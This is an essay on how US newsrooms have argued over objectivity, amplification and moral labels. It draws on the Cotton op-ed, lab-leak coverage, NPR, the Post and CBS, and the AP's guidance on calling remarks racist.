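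People who dislike a view can call any coverage of it amplification. Singal gives two examples in *It Isn’t Journalism’s Job To Hand-Hold People To The Correct Moral Conclusions*. In April 2022 the *Times* profiled Christopher Rufo, an activist who campaigned against diversity training and critical race theory. The reporter, Trip Gabriel, quoted Rufo's critics and showed where he had misled people. For instance, Rufo had publicised arrests of Disney employees for child sex crimes without mentioning that none of the cases involved children at Disney's parks. This was roughly the kind of story Sullivan had recommended writing about Cotton. Damon Kiesow, who holds a chair in digital editing at the Missouri School of Journalism, nevertheless called it "amplification and normalization". He objected to the flattering photograph at the top and would have opened with the director of a local anti-hate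 group.

Singal's other example is Josh Harkinson's 2016 profile in *Mother Jones* of Richard Spencer, a white nationalist. Critics still cite it as a puff piece, largely because the magazine called Spencer "dapper" in a headline on social media. But Harkinson spent enough time with Spencer to learn that he couldn't define who counted as white. Spencer also said that at university he had known Stephen Miller, by then a senior adviser to Trump's campaign, and that he was glad nobody had written about it. A former member of the same student club confirmed that the two had worked together on an event, though Miller denied any relationship. A reporter who interviewed only Spencer's opponents would probably not have found this out.

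Although Sullivan isn't responsible for Kiesow's opinion of a photograph, the Rufo episode counts against her assurance that readers would still hear about views the op-ed page refused, because some journalists wanted to restrict the news stories too.

Critics also worried about the people working in newsrooms. *A Letter on Justice and Open Debate* (2020), published in Harper's on July 7 and signed by about 150 writers and academics, supported the protests and called Trump a threat to democracy. It also warned of "a vogue for public shaming and ostracism" and of institutions that handed out "hasty and disproportionate punishments". Cohen, Greenberg, Singal, Weiss and Yglesias signed it, as did Michelle Goldberg, who had called Cotton's op-ed fascist a month earlier.

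Her signature helps explain what the signatories were asking for. They welcomed "even caustic counter-speech", so they could not object to Goldberg attacking the op-ed as hard as she liked, only to someone losing a job over it. That distinction is usable, but the signatories named no cases. They wrote that editors "are fired for running controversial pieces", and readers had to guess whether this meant Bennet, whose failure to read the piece complicates his case. The letter was still drawing criticism in 2026, when Bustillos, in *After the Harper’s Letter*, accused the signatories of "paying lip service" to equality.

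Bari Weiss gave details a week later in her resignation letter, writing that colleagues had called her a Nazi and a racist and had posted axe emojis beside her name on the company's internal message system. She thought the *Times* no longer treated truth as "a process of collective discovery" but as an orthodoxy that an enlightened few already knew. By her account, editors had stopped suggesting op-eds that might cause a backlash, and any that didn't promote progressive causes ran only after every line had been "massaged, negotiated and caveated." Her letter is strong evidence of how some colleagues treated her, but weaker evidence of how many articles readers missed, because outsiders can't easily count op-eds that nobody dared to suggest.

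Bennet later wrote that the paper's problem had gone "from liberal bias to illiberal bias", in a passage quoted in TheWrap's *Former NYT Editorial Page Editor Blasts the Paper for ‘Shutting Down Debate’*. He meant that the paper had moved from favouring one side of the argument to trying to end the argument. He thought editors now needed the courage to report truths that their own side feared would harm its cause.

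Some on the left thought this worry was misplaced. In *Tom Cotton Is Not a Free Speech Martyr*, Heer (2020) accused pundits of whitewashing a dangerous call to turn the military on American citizens because they were addicted to a story about the culture war. He was right that a senator could find another platform. But the critics' better argument was that readers wouldn't see the next such piece and that junior editors would think twice before accepting it.

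### What the country thought of Cotton's idea

Polls from that week can test Cohen's claim that Cotton spoke for millions. In a Morning Consult survey conducted from May 31 to June 1, 58 percent of registered voters supported having the military supplement city police, and 30 percent opposed it. The Week put the surprising finding in its headline, *A plurality of Democrats would support calling in the U.S. military*. More voters, 72 percent, supported calling in the National Guard, according to Mediaite's *More Than 7 in 10 Americans Support Calling in National Guard*.

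When Morning Consult asked again from June 3 to June 5, during the uproar at the *Times*, support among all adults for calling in the military had already dropped from 55 to 42 percent, and 48 percent now opposed it. Morning Consult's *Backing for Military Presence at Floyd Protests Declines* (2020) attributed most of the drop to Democrats, whose support fell from 48 to 20 percent. Republican support hardly changed. By then the protests had become calmer, and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, and his predecessor James Mattis had both spoken against using troops.

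An ABC News/Ipsos poll of 706 adults on June 3 and 4 had a different result, with 52 percent in favour of deploying the military and 47 percent against. Karson (2020) noted in *52% of Americans support deploying military to control violent protests* that the question covered only violent protests. That restriction probably explains much of the gap. Sixty percent of Hispanic respondents approved, but 73 percent of Black respondents disapproved.

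None of these questions exactly matched Cotton's proposal. Morning Consult asked about cities calling in the military, while Cotton wanted the president to be able to send it, perhaps against a governor's wishes. People who supported the first might well have opposed the second. Even so, the polls make it hard to treat the idea as outside respectable opinion. On June 1 nearly half of Democrats supported something like it, and few of them could have been trying to defend Trump. This counts against Rosen's doubt that anyone could defend the administration's side honestly.

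Popularity doesn't make a factual claim about antifa true, so the polls don't show that the *Times* should have run the piece. Editors also shouldn't use polls to decide which questions are open to debate, since an editor who relied on majority support would have had to change the answer within a week.

Using troops at protests was still an issue in June 2025, when Trump deployed the National Guard and Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, over the governor's objections. The Schar School (2025) and the *Washington Post* found Americans split on the deployment, with Republicans overwhelmingly in favour of using the Guard and most Democrats against. Readers in 2020 had a good reason to learn how a senator would argue for using troops this way, whether in an op-ed or in Sullivan's news story.

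### The laboratory in Wuhan

Welch predicted that journalists would be sloppy where they shared a sympathy and commit "actual malfeasance" where they shared a revulsion. The case critics cite most also involves Tom Cotton. In remarks on Fox News in February 2020, quoted in Tablet, he said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, but that because China had been dishonest, "we need to at least ask the question". The *Washington Post* reported that he was repeating a "conspiracy theory" that experts had "debunked", and the *Times* called it a "fringe theory".

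Fifteen months later the *Post* removed both terms from its article. In the correction, reprinted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the editors admitted that "then as now, there was no determination about the origins of the virus." Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist whom the article had quoted, said the reporter had left out his statements supporting the laboratory hypothesis. The *Times* had added no correction by the end of May 2021, though its newsletter writer David Leonhardt described the press's dismissal of the theory as "groupthink, exacerbated by partisan polarization."

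Cotton's defenders slightly simplify the story. He did rank the possibilities sensibly, with a natural origin first, a laboratory accident second and a deliberate release last, but he posted that ranking after the *Post*'s article went online. Ebright himself thought Cotton had seemed open to talk of biological warfare in the Fox interview, but Al Tompkins of the Poynter Institute watched it again and found Cotton "pretty nuanced".

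The charge that the lab-leak theory was racist mattered as much as the word "debunked". In May 2021 Apoorva Mandavilli, who covered global health for the *Times*, tweeted that people might one day admit the theory's "racist roots". She soon deleted the tweet, saying it was badly phrased, and called the pandemic's origin "an important line of reporting", according to Fox News' *Media top headlines May 27*. Some people did use the theory to stir up hatred of Chinese people, but their motives are not evidence about what happened in a laboratory. As an essay in CJR argued that year, a theory can be true even if the people spreading it use it in a racist way, and false even if it is respectable.

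CJR also warned against treating the change of mood as a vindication, because nobody had found direct evidence of a leak, and nobody has since. Al Jazeera's Arabic-language report *The White House reveals new threads on the spread of the coronavirus* says that in August 2026 the White House was promoting the laboratory explanation without any new scientific study. Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter sympathetic to the theory, quotes a January 2025 US intelligence memo. The CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in thinking a research accident more likely, but with "low confidence", while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured contact with an animal.

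Moral and political revulsion did lead journalists to overstate what they knew in this case. But the *Post* and the *Times* published those articles four months before Lowery's op-ed, so the episode doesn't show what happened when newsrooms followed him. The reporters used a conventional technique. They asked established experts and deferred to them, much as their predecessors had deferred to the State Department about the Bolsheviks. Under Lowery's own rules, they would have had to say what was unknown. The episode does show why applying a moral label requires more care than making an ordinary factual judgment. After an editor has called a hypothesis racist, a colleague who wants to investigate it has to worry about her reputation as well as her evidence.

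### Wilder, Gaza and NPR

Emily Wilder's case complicates the charge that moral clarity closes debate, because the AP fired her in the name of objectivity. A few days earlier, conservative students at Stanford, where she had studied, had publicised her past activism for Palestinian rights. The AP said she had broken its social media rules while working there, and Wilder said nobody would tell her which tweets had broken them. Her firing had every element of the Harper's complaint, including outside pressure, a hurried manager and a punishment out of proportion to the offence. But Wilder was the one questioning neutral language, and had tweeted that saying "war" but not "siege and occupation" was a political choice. Traditional rules on objectivity can also silence people, and campaigners on the right know how to use them.

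The Gaza war produced a similar reversal in the autumn of 2023. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, British ministers and many supporters of Israel demanded that the BBC call the attackers terrorists in its own voice. The BBC attributed the word to governments instead. Its world affairs editor, John Simpson, said it wasn't the broadcaster's job to tell people whom to condemn. A month later, more than 750 journalists signed an open letter asking Western newsrooms to describe Israel's conduct with the words "apartheid", "ethnic cleansing" and "genocide". The *Los Angeles Times* reportedly barred staff who had signed from covering the war for at least three months.

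Both groups were asking for moral clarity. Each believed that the evidence was plain and that editors were hiding it behind mild words, so the demand itself is not partisan. Whether a newsroom becomes partisan depends on which of these demands it grants. An editor who would write "genocide" but not "terrorist", or the reverse, needs to show that the evidence for the chosen word is better.

Attribution didn't prevent errors, either. On October 17, 2023, a *Times* headline called an explosion at a Gaza hospital an Israeli strike, adding "Palestinians Say". Israel blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket, and American intelligence agencies came to agree. The editors later wrote that they had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas. Critics took the headline as a sign of bias, and perhaps it was, but the paper made the mistake while following the traditional practice of reporting what one side said.

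Conservatives revived the charge of moralising in the autumn of 2024 over a dispute at CBS. The anchor Tony Dokoupil had challenged the author Ta-Nehisi Coates on air about his book's treatment of Israel, and staff at the network complained. National Review's *Immoral Clarity*, a scathing account of the episode, says that for promoters of moral clarity, when the facts get in the way, "the facts have to go." The article is persuasive when it faults Coates for flattening a long history. Though it describes its opponents as people who think they have "a monopoly on virtue," it shows no doubt about its writer's own virtue.

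The most detailed accusation from inside a newsroom came in April 2024 from Uri Berliner, a business editor who had worked at NPR for 25 years. He published it in The Free Press, the website Weiss founded after leaving the *Times*. Berliner looked up the voter registrations of NPR's editorial staff in Washington, DC, and found 87 Democrats and no Republicans. He complained that after Floyd's death NPR's leaders had taken systemic racism as a given instead of asking reporters to investigate how much of it there was and where. He also recalled a respected colleague saying it was good that NPR wasn't following the Hunter Biden laptop story, because the story could help Trump.

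NPR suspended Berliner for five days for publishing elsewhere without permission, and he resigned. Steve Inskeep, one of its best-known hosts, replied that he lived in Washington and was registered with no party, so the count of 87 Democrats and no Republicans left out people like him. Washington is also overwhelmingly Democratic, and only about one voter in twenty there is a registered Republican, though a random group of 87 would still have included a handful.

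Registrations are evidence about the staff, not the stories. The remark about the laptop is more damaging, if Berliner reported it correctly, because a journalist who drops a story to avoid helping a candidate is doing what Sulzberger refused to do over Rod Rosenstein. But Berliner also gave evidence against a simple partisan explanation. When someone asked a member of NPR's science desk why they had been so dismissive of the laboratory-leak theory, the journalist compared it with the Bush administration's false claims about Iraqi weapons. Apparently they didn't want to be fooled by a government again. Journalists can err in one party's favour because of a lesson they sincerely drew from an earlier mistake.

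### The *Post* and CBS set a different line

In February 2025 Jeff Bezos, the owner of the *Washington Post*, told its staff that the opinion section would now publish pieces every day in support of "personal liberties and free markets". It would cover other topics too, but "viewpoints opposing those pillars will be left to be published by others." He said a newspaper no longer needed to bring its readers every opinion because the internet did that. David Shipley, the opinion editor, resigned. Ruth Marcus, a longtime columnist, also resigned after the publisher refused to run her column disagreeing with the new policy. Adam O'Neal, who took over the section that summer, promised that it would also be "unapologetically patriotic".

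Nobody at the *Times* in 2020 had written anything as explicit as Bezos's rule. It excludes opinions for their content, even when they are accurate, so it could keep out a well-sourced op-ed for public ownership of the railways, though editors might apply it loosely. In his defence, he announced the rule openly and applied it only to opinion, not news. Magazines have long worked this way, and readers can still find socialist arguments in *The Nation*. Cohen's worry about a single acceptable truth still applies, and Marcus's column suggests that the rule also applied to debate about the rule itself.

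CBS is a harder case because it concerns the news. In October 2025 Paramount, the network's owner, bought The Free Press and made Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News. Dokoupil became anchor of the evening news in January 2026, and the programme published five principles, including "We love America." Like LAist's statement about racism, that principle appeals to a particular audience and could make some true stories awkward to tell. A CBS reporter might hesitate, for example, to report evidence that American soldiers had committed a crime.

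The biggest dispute came in December 2025, when Weiss held back a report by *60 Minutes*, the network's investigative programme, a few hours before broadcast. The report was about the prison in El Salvador where the Trump administration had sent Venezuelan migrants. Weiss wanted more reporting, particularly an interview with a senior official defending the policy, and said that editors regularly hold stories that aren't ready. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, told colleagues that lawyers and the standards department had cleared the report and that the administration had declined to take part. She called the decision political and argued that officials had a "kill switch" if they could stop a story by refusing an interview. CBS broadcast the report on January 18 with added statements from the administration, but no interview and few other changes.

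Weiss's principle was reasonable, and it also counts against Masha Gessen's refusal to print a Russian denial. A fair reporter must ask for a response and use what comes back, but fairness can't depend on the subject agreeing to an interview. The eventual broadcast suggests that a few written statements would have been enough in December. Weiss can also be judged by her own 2020 letter, in which she complained that articles against the consensus at the *Times* appeared only after endless negotiation over every line. Alfonsi could have said the same of her own report.

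### Whether one rule could separate the cases

Many people who supported the *Times*'s staff in 2020 were appalled by Bezos and Weiss, while many who signed or admired the Harper's letter weren't bothered by either. Either group might be right, but to claim that it is defending fair journalism and not just its own politics, it needs a rule that doesn't depend on which views are good.

One candidate rule is that anyone who withdraws, delays or punishes a piece of journalism must name a specific fault and let the journalist fix it. The *Times* met half of this rule, since its editors' note listed faults in Cotton's op-ed but disowned the piece instead of correcting it. The AP broke the rule when it fired Wilder, if her account is right. Weiss appeared to follow it by naming a missing interview, but she then broadcast the report without one, so it is less clear that she followed it in practice.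 Bezos broke it because his policy can exclude a piece that has no fault. This is a good rule for editors, but it doesn't separate the 2020 cases from the 2025 ones.

Another possible rule is that owners shouldn't decide which opinions or stories run. Bezos clearly broke it, but so did Sulzberger, whose family controls the *Times* and who demanded Bennet's resignation. Supporters of the staff would reply that Sulzberger was responding to his journalists, while Bezos overrode some of his. But then an owner's intervention would be judged by whether the staff agreed with it, and the staff of a large American newspaper are not neutral.

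Readers could also ask whether an editor would make the same decision if the politics were reversed. Would the *Times* have run a Democratic senator's call for troops against armed right-wing rioters, and would its staff have said that the piece put colleagues in danger? Would Weiss have held a report on a Democratic president's deportations because the White House wouldn't give an interview? This is the right question, but outsiders can't answer it from a single case. They would need to compare years of decisions, and editors rarely disclose their decisions to keep something out of the paper.

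The rule most likely to distinguish these cases is that a news organisation shouldn't change its coverage to please officials who can hurt its owner's business. The journalists who tweeted against Cotton were defying the administration. Amazon and Bezos's rocket company both have large federal contracts. Paramount needed a regulator's approval for its 2025 merger with Skydance, and got it after Skydance promised more diverse viewpoints and an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS. When Weiss held the prison report, Paramount was trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, a deal that would also need government approval. Liberals and conservatives could both accept this rule, because each expects to be out of power eventually. But an owner's business interests don't prove an editor's motive. Bezos has said that he believes in free markets, and Weiss had been arguing for more conservative voices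 since her days at the *Times*, long before this administration took office.

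## When a news report may call something racist

The word reporters argued over most was "racist". Some editors avoided it because they thought it would put opinion into the news, and their critics objected that this omitted a fact.

Both had a point, because "racist" is what philosophers call a thick term, a word that describes and condemns at once. "Wrong" is different because it condemns an act without saying what sort of act it was. "Cruel" is another thick term. A reporter who calls a prison guard cruel tells readers that the guard made people suffer for no good reason and that he shouldn't have. Evidence can still show that the word doesn't fit. If the guard never hurt or frightened anyone, he wasn't cruel, however much the reporter dislikes him.

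In July 2019 Ibram X. Kendi, who wrote *How to Be an Antiracist*, said on an NPR programme that "racist is a descriptive term". Keith Woods, then NPR's vice president for diversity and training, said on the network that month that such words are "not just descriptive; there's a moral judgment that sits behind them". Journal-isms, a column on race and the news business, included both remarks in *Media Labeling of Tweets Seems Unprecedented*.

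Hardly anyone in American public life defends racism, but people disagree about which statements and policies the word covers. A dictionary can't settle this disagreement, because anyone who broadens the definition also condemns more statements and policies, and people choose their definitions partly with that in mind.

### The AP's rule against "racially charged"

For years, large newsrooms used phrases like "racially charged" and "racially tinged" instead of "racist". Before the Associated Press changed its rules, its head of standards, John Daniszewski, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the agency was "very cautious about throwing around accusations". It preferred to report what someone had done and let readers judge.

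The phrase "racially charged" indicates that a remark involved race but not how, so an editor could apply it equally to a threat against a Black family and to a sermon condemning the threat.

On March 29, 2019, the AP announced a new entry in its stylebook, which most American newspapers follow or adapt. The AP told journalists not to use "racially charged or similar terms as euphemisms for racist or racism" when the plainer words are "truly applicable" (quoted in The Hill, *Associated Press offers new guidance to media on ‘racially charged’ vs ‘racist’*). The best-known rule in favour of blunt language about racism therefore predates George Floyd's death, and the 2020 protests that followed, by more than a year.

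Berendzen (2019), in *AP Stylebook adds new umbrella entry for race-related coverage*, reprinted the whole entry on the word "racist". It defines racism as racial discrimination, feelings of hatred or bigotry towards people of another race, or a doctrine that races differ in character or intelligence and that one is superior. Under the entry, journalists should start with the facts and ask whether the statement or action meets the definition. They should also talk to colleagues from different backgrounds and, at the AP, to senior managers.

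The entry adds that this assessment "need not involve examining the motivation of the person who spoke or acted". Editors had often avoided the word because they couldn't know what a speaker was thinking, and NPR gave the same reason in 2017 for not calling Trump's false statements lies. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, but calling an act racist doesn't always require knowing the person's state of mind. For example, a landlord who turns away Black tenants because he thinks his other tenants would leave is discriminating by race, whatever he feels about Black people.

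An editor can apply the first two parts of the definition, doctrine and discrimination, without considering motive. Establishing the third, feelings of hatred, requires considering a person's state of mind, so a careful editor would rely on one of the first two.

The AP was stricter about labelling people. It told journalists generally to avoid calling anyone "a racist", since it is much harder to fit a person to a definition than a sentence. The same entry suggests "racially divisive" as an alternative when "racist" isn't right, while the version Poynter (2019) reprinted lists "racially divisive" among the euphemisms. These instructions are consistent, because a mild phrase is a euphemism only when the facts support a stronger one. But the AP didn't say how clear a case had to be, so an editor who wanted to avoid trouble could always decide that "racist" didn't quite apply.

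### Trump's "go back" tweets

The rule's first big test came on July 14, 2019, when Trump wrote on Twitter about "'Progressive' Democrat Congresswomen" who, he claimed, had come from countries with the worst and most corrupt governments in the world. He said they were now "loudly and viciously telling the people of the United States" how to run their government, and asked why they didn't "go back and help fix the totally broken and crime infested places" they came from. Some listeners later complained to NPR that reports left out his suggestion that the women then come back with solutions.

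He named nobody, but he clearly meant Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ayanna Pressley, Rashida Tlaib and Ilhan Omar, four women of colour in the House of Representatives. Three were born in the United States. Omar was born in Somalia and had been an American citizen for about half her life.

CNN called the tweets racist early on. *News Media Wrestle With How To Describe Some Of Trump's Tweets* (Folkenflik, 2019) reports that most other organisations first wrote "controversial" or "racially charged", then quoted critics who said "racist". The Columbia Journalism Review noticed that even the AP's lead story at first used the word only with attribution. Less than four months earlier, the AP had told journalists to stop using euphemisms for "racist". By Monday morning the AP and NPR were calling the tweets racist in their own voice, and the *Washington Post* and CBS News soon did the same.

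On Monday the *New York Times* homepage said Trump was "under fire for comments condemned as racist", while the *Wall Street Journal* quoted other people calling them racist rather than doing so itself. *USA Today* reported what he had written without adding adjectives, according to Poynter.

The *Post*'s executive editor, Marty Baron, explained its choice in a statement that Journal-isms quotes. He said the paper had usually been cautious because its job was to inform readers "as dispassionately as possible". But "go back" was a longstanding slur against Black Americans and other minorities, so senior editors had concluded that "racist" was the proper word for Trump's language. That same year, Baron reprimanded Lowery for his tweets about the Tea Party. Baron's position was at least coherent, since he let the *Post* use the word in a news story after editors discussed it and objected to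 a reporter making the judgment alone on Twitter.

Brit Hume, a political analyst at Fox News, called the tweets "nativist, xenophobic, counterfactual and politically stupid" but said they didn't meet the standard definition of racist, according to The Hill's *Brit Hume*. He cited Merriam-Webster's first definition of racism, a belief that race is the main determinant of people's traits and makes one race inherently superior. AllSides' *Merriam-Webster appears to jab Brit Hume for citing its first definition* (2019) reported that the dictionary's Twitter account then appeared to make fun of him.

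Hume objected only to the descriptive part of "racist" and was not asking anyone to be neutral. He also called the tweets "xenophobic", which is a thick term too, and "politically stupid", which is plain abuse. He was right on the definition he chose, because nothing in the tweets ranks the races by ability. The answer could be different on the AP's definition, which includes discrimination.

Howard Kurtz, who covered the media for Fox News, argued that a news report should go no further than calling Trump's tweets "racially charged, incendiary, divisive", because Trump denied any racist intent. Kurtz granted that the tweets were close to the old "go back to Africa" taunts. Media Matters' *Fox News media analyst Howard Kurtz complains about media labeling Trump's tweets* has the transcript. If a denial were enough to rule out the label, a newspaper could call people racist only if they accepted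 the description. "Incendiary" and "divisive" also condemn Trump, but more vaguely.

### Woods's case for dropping the label

The most serious argument against using the word came from inside NPR, in *Report On Racism, But Ditch The Labels* (Woods, 2019). Woods did not defend the tweets, traditional objectivity or the euphemisms, which he called "warm-spit phrases". As a paperboy in New Orleans he had read the *Times-Picayune*'s distorted coverage of Black and poor residents, and he had entered journalism forty years earlier to tear down an idea of objectivity that protected white supremacy.

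His first argument was that journalists had no standard for calling something racist. One headline writer might call a remark insensitive and the next call a similar one racist. If NPR applied his own standards, he wrote, the president and many others would have crossed the line decades before. He asked whether the president's tweets from the previous week or the previous year had not been racist too. Journalists had preferred "racially insensitive" for so long, he argued, that nobody had reason to trust their sudden confidence.

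Woods's second argument was that journalism could expose racism only as long as the public believed reporters kept some distance from what they covered. Cable news had already made reporting hard to tell apart from commentary. If reporters made moral judgments too, their work would "look and sound indistinguishable from the noise".

So he wanted reporters to quote people, cite sources and add context, and to leave the label to opinion writers, preachers and the people Trump had insulted. As an example of context, he wrote that Trump's words "mirror those of avowed racists and xenophobes" going back to the country's beginnings. He thought this needed only a basic knowledge of history, not a moral opinion.

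That sentence uses the word "racists", but only for people who accepted the description, and it leaves the reader to draw the conclusion about Trump. Dean Baquet, the *Times*'s executive editor, also preferred to quote Trump's remarks and put them in perspective, which he called "much more powerful than the use of a word". But when asked when the *Times* had used the word, he mentioned segregationist demonstrators in 1957, according to Jezebel's *New York Times Staff Seems Pretty Fed Up With Dean Baquet's Explanations*. A strict version of Woods's rule would be hard to apply to such cases, because few readers would want a history of segregation to say that its supporters' beliefs were racist only "according to critics". Anyone who agrees with those readers accepts that the word can state a fact, and the remaining question is how strong the evidence must be.

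Mark Memmott, NPR's standards editor, had helped make the decision and debated it with Woods on the network's podcast *Code Switch*. He agreed that "racist" was a heavy word, and said NPR had almost never used it this way. He was persuaded this time because Trump had aimed an old racist phrase at four particular women of colour. Woods replied that this described one event, not a policy, but said he "could live with a policy that said something as specific as that". A written standard would therefore have dealt with his first argument. But he said his main concern was credibility, and a standard would help with that only if listeners noticed it.

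Erik Wemple, the *Post*'s media critic, thought Memmott was obviously right, because reporters characterise things all the time, calling a plan socialist or supply-side, or a border policy hard-line. These examples don't quite answer Woods, because a politician may happily call his own border policy hard-line, but very few will accept "racist" as a description of anything they have said.

NPR kept the label. Its public editor, Elizabeth Jensen, who handled audience complaints, concluded in *'Racist,' Not 'Racially Charged'* (2019) that the decision was justified because NPR's reporters had explained where the phrase came from. The emails she received were evenly split. Some came from self-described Democrats who thought the tweets were plainly wrong and wanted NPR to let them work that out for themselves. Jensen warned that people who write in are a small and often partisan part of the audience,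 so her count doesn't show whether Woods was right about credibility.

### Four ways to report the tweets

Applying these positions to the same event makes their practical differences easier to see. The following example sentences are invented, and the first is a bare quotation.

> President Trump asked on Twitter on Sunday why some "Progressive" Democratic congresswomen didn't "go back" to the countries they "originally came from."

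This is accurate, because Trump did write these words. But a reader who knows nothing about the women will probably assume that they are all immigrants, when three of them are not. Reporters had misled readers in a similar way when they quoted Joseph McCarthy's charges. Leaving out Trump's suggestion that the women come back also gave his supporters a reason to call the report unfair.

The second version reports the criticism.

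> Democrats condemned as racist President Trump's tweets telling four congresswomen to "go back" to other countries.

Now the report describes only how Democrats reacted, so it would be true even if the tweets weren't racist and the Democrats were being absurd. The reader learns that the parties are fighting but not who is right, and may even conclude that "racist" is merely what Democrats call Republicans. The *Times*'s homepage was worse in one respect, because "condemned as racist" left out who had condemned the tweets. Attribution is more useful when it names someone with a particular reason to know, such as one of the four women.

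The third version is close to what Woods wanted.

President Trump told four congresswomen of color, all US citizens and three born in the country, to "go back" to the places they came from. Americans have long used the same taunt against Black people and immigrants.

This makes several claims, and each could turn out to be wrong. A birth certificate could refute the claim about where the women were born. A historian could object that people mostly used the taunt against political radicals of any colour. That objection has some merit, since Michigan Public's *'Go Back Where You Came From'* (2019) reports that Americans have aimed the taunt at many different groups. So we can't tell from the phrase's history alone whether Trump's use of it was racist or, as Hume believed, only nativist.

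The stronger evidence is Trump's mistake about the three women's origins. He contrasted them with "the people of the United States", though they were as American by birth as he was. He and his allies said that the tweets were about ideology and that people who disliked the country could leave. But his own mother was born in Scotland, and many white politicians with an immigrant parent had criticised the government without anyone telling them to go back to Europe. Kendi made the same comparison, asking why white people are rarely, if ever, told to go back to their country.

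The third version gives readers nearly all of this but leaves out the conclusion. Most can draw their own, but those who don't see why it matters where the women were born may miss the point, and they most need the explanation. The third version is also slightly evasive, because an editor who arranges the facts to support only one conclusion has made an accusation without having the newspaper state it. Trump's defenders can't ask for a correction of a word the newspaper never used.

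The last version adds the label and keeps the evidence.

> In racist tweets on Sunday, President Trump told four congresswomen of color, all US citizens and three born in the country, to "go back" to the places they came from. Americans have long used the same taunt against Black people and immigrants.

Calling the tweets racist asserts everything in the third version, and also that the tweets meet a definition of racism and deserve the condemnation the word carries. Anything that refuted the third version would weaken this claim. So would evidence that Trump had told white critics born in America to go back to their ancestors' countries, because then he would not have been treating people differently by race. Under the AP's definition, me-too editors and sceptics will both find the label right only if they accept that treating native-born citizens as foreigners because of their race is discrimination.

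Reporters have good reason to call Trump's remarks about four congresswomen racist. He complained that the women had no business telling Americans how to run the country, and his only ground for treating them as outsiders was where he supposed they came from.

A reader of the last version loses very little information, though someone who accepts every fact but uses Hume's definition may decide the newspaper is against him and stop reading. The bigger danger is that the label will later be repeated without the facts that support it. Jensen noticed that this happened with "racist" on NPR's hourly newscasts, which have only seconds for each item, and that people who left the radio on all day heard the repetition as piling on.

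### What the other style changes did

In the summer of 2020, newsrooms changed many other words, and people often discussed the changes as one movement. Some changes gave readers more information, some gave them less, and some were a matter of respect.

The AP's rule on "officer-involved shooting" clearly gave readers more information. The agency had warned its own staff against the phrase in 2015 and listed it among clichés in 2017. On August 24, 2020, the day after a policeman in Kenosha, Wisconsin, shot Jacob Blake, a Black man, the AP published a separate entry telling journalists to "avoid this vague jargon" and to ask the police who had fired. If the police wouldn't answer, the story should say so. Unlike "racist", "the police shot someone" describes an act without judging it, so an editor who thinks the shooting was justified can print it as easily as one who doesn't.

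In *Major Media Outlets Can't Stop Describing Police Violence As 'Officer-Involved' Incidents*, HuffPost examined whether journalists followed the rule and concluded that it "didn't work." The analysis covered about 136,000 articles on deaths and injuries by police that 35 newspapers published between 2000 and 2021. The phrase "officer-involved" appeared in 5 percent of the articles in 2000, 15 percent in 2019 and as many as 20 percent in some months of early 2020. The share fell to low single digits after Floyd's murder but was back up to 8 percent by August 2021.

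The figures don't really support that. Eight percent is about half the 2019 share. But the drop can't be credited to the AP's rule either, because it began before the rule and may only reflect the many articles about Floyd, who wasn't shot. The count also included articles that merely quoted a police officer using the phrase.

The AP went further in a 2024 chapter on criminal justice, warning that police accounts in the first hours after a crime "are very incomplete and can be inaccurate" (Poynter, 2024). This warning probably matters more than the rule on wording, because a reporter can write "police shot a man who was pointing a gun" in the active voice and still be wrong about the gun.

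In 2020 the AP told journalists not to print "Kung Flu", a nickname for Covid-19 that Trump had used, even in a direct quotation. They were to paraphrase and refer to a racist slur for the disease, according to guidance reprinted by Missouri State University (2020). As stated, the rule replaces the evidence with the label, which is the reverse of what Woods and Baquet recommended. A reader who has never heard the nickname can't tell how bad it was or whether "racist" is fair, though there are good reasons not to repeat some slurs.

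The AP's guidance on "riot" could make reporting more precise or more euphemistic. The AP defined a riot as "a wild or violent disturbance of the peace involving a group of people", and asked journalists to take care in choosing between that word and "protest", "unrest" or "uprising", and to call only people who loot "looters". This is ordinary precision, and Senator Cotton had insisted on the same distinction when he defended his op-ed. But the AP also suggested "unrest" as a milder word, partly because a focus on rioting had in the past stigmatised people protesting against lynching and police brutality. An editor who calls a night of arson "unrest" to avoid distracting from the protesters' grievance is using a euphemism, like "officer-involved shooting".

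Capitalising "Black" added no information about events to a news report. The AP announced the change on June 19, 2020, and Daniszewski (2020), in *The decision to capitalize Black*, said the capital conveyed "an essential and shared sense of history, identity and community". It also matched "Latino" and "Asian American". The *New York Times* followed on June 30, after consulting more than 100 staff, according to Journal-isms' *‘White,’ ‘Brown’ to Remain Lowercase*. The paper's 1930 decision to capitalise "Negro" had been a milestone for Black Americans, so both sides of the argument knew that a capital letter could show respect.

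On July 20 the AP said it would keep "white" in lower case. In *Why we will lowercase white*, the agency argues that white people generally don't share a history and culture in the way Black people do, or the experience of discrimination for their skin colour, and that people outside America disagree about who is white. It also feared that capitalising the word, as white supremacists do, would lend legitimacy to their beliefs. The *Times* also gave the first of these reasons.

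The *Washington Post* took the opposite view at the end of July. The Hill's *Washington Post to capitalize Black, white in stories* reported the paper's argument that "White" should also be capitalized because European immigrants of many nationalities, some of whom had faced discrimination themselves, had merged into a group with its own cultural and historical influence. KSL's *AP says it will capitalize Black but not white* reported that CNN and Fox News agreed with the *Post*, for consistency, while the *Wall Street Journal* sided with the *Times*. The outlets don't seem to have split along partisan lines.

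The AP's point about white supremacists is its weakest, because bigots' support for an idea doesn't make it wrong, just as their enthusiasm for the laboratory-leak theory didn't make that theory false. The rest of the dispute is about whether white Americans share an identity. That is a real question about society, but neither answer will misinform readers about a trial or an election, so critics who treated the capital letter as proof that newsrooms had given up on facts chose a poor example.

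### Conditions for using the label

A newsroom that wants to call something racist in its own voice should first define the word. The definition needn't appear in every article, but it should be public and exist before the event. In August 2019, when staff asked Baquet what standard the *Times* used, he answered, "You know, we actually should have a written standard," according to The Federalist's *The New York Times Is Clueless About Conservatives* (2019), a hostile account of the meeting. The Daily Beast reported that the paper's standards editor was working on one. Without a written standard, a reader who thought the *Times* was wrong about the tweets couldn't tell whether he disagreed with its facts or its use of the word.

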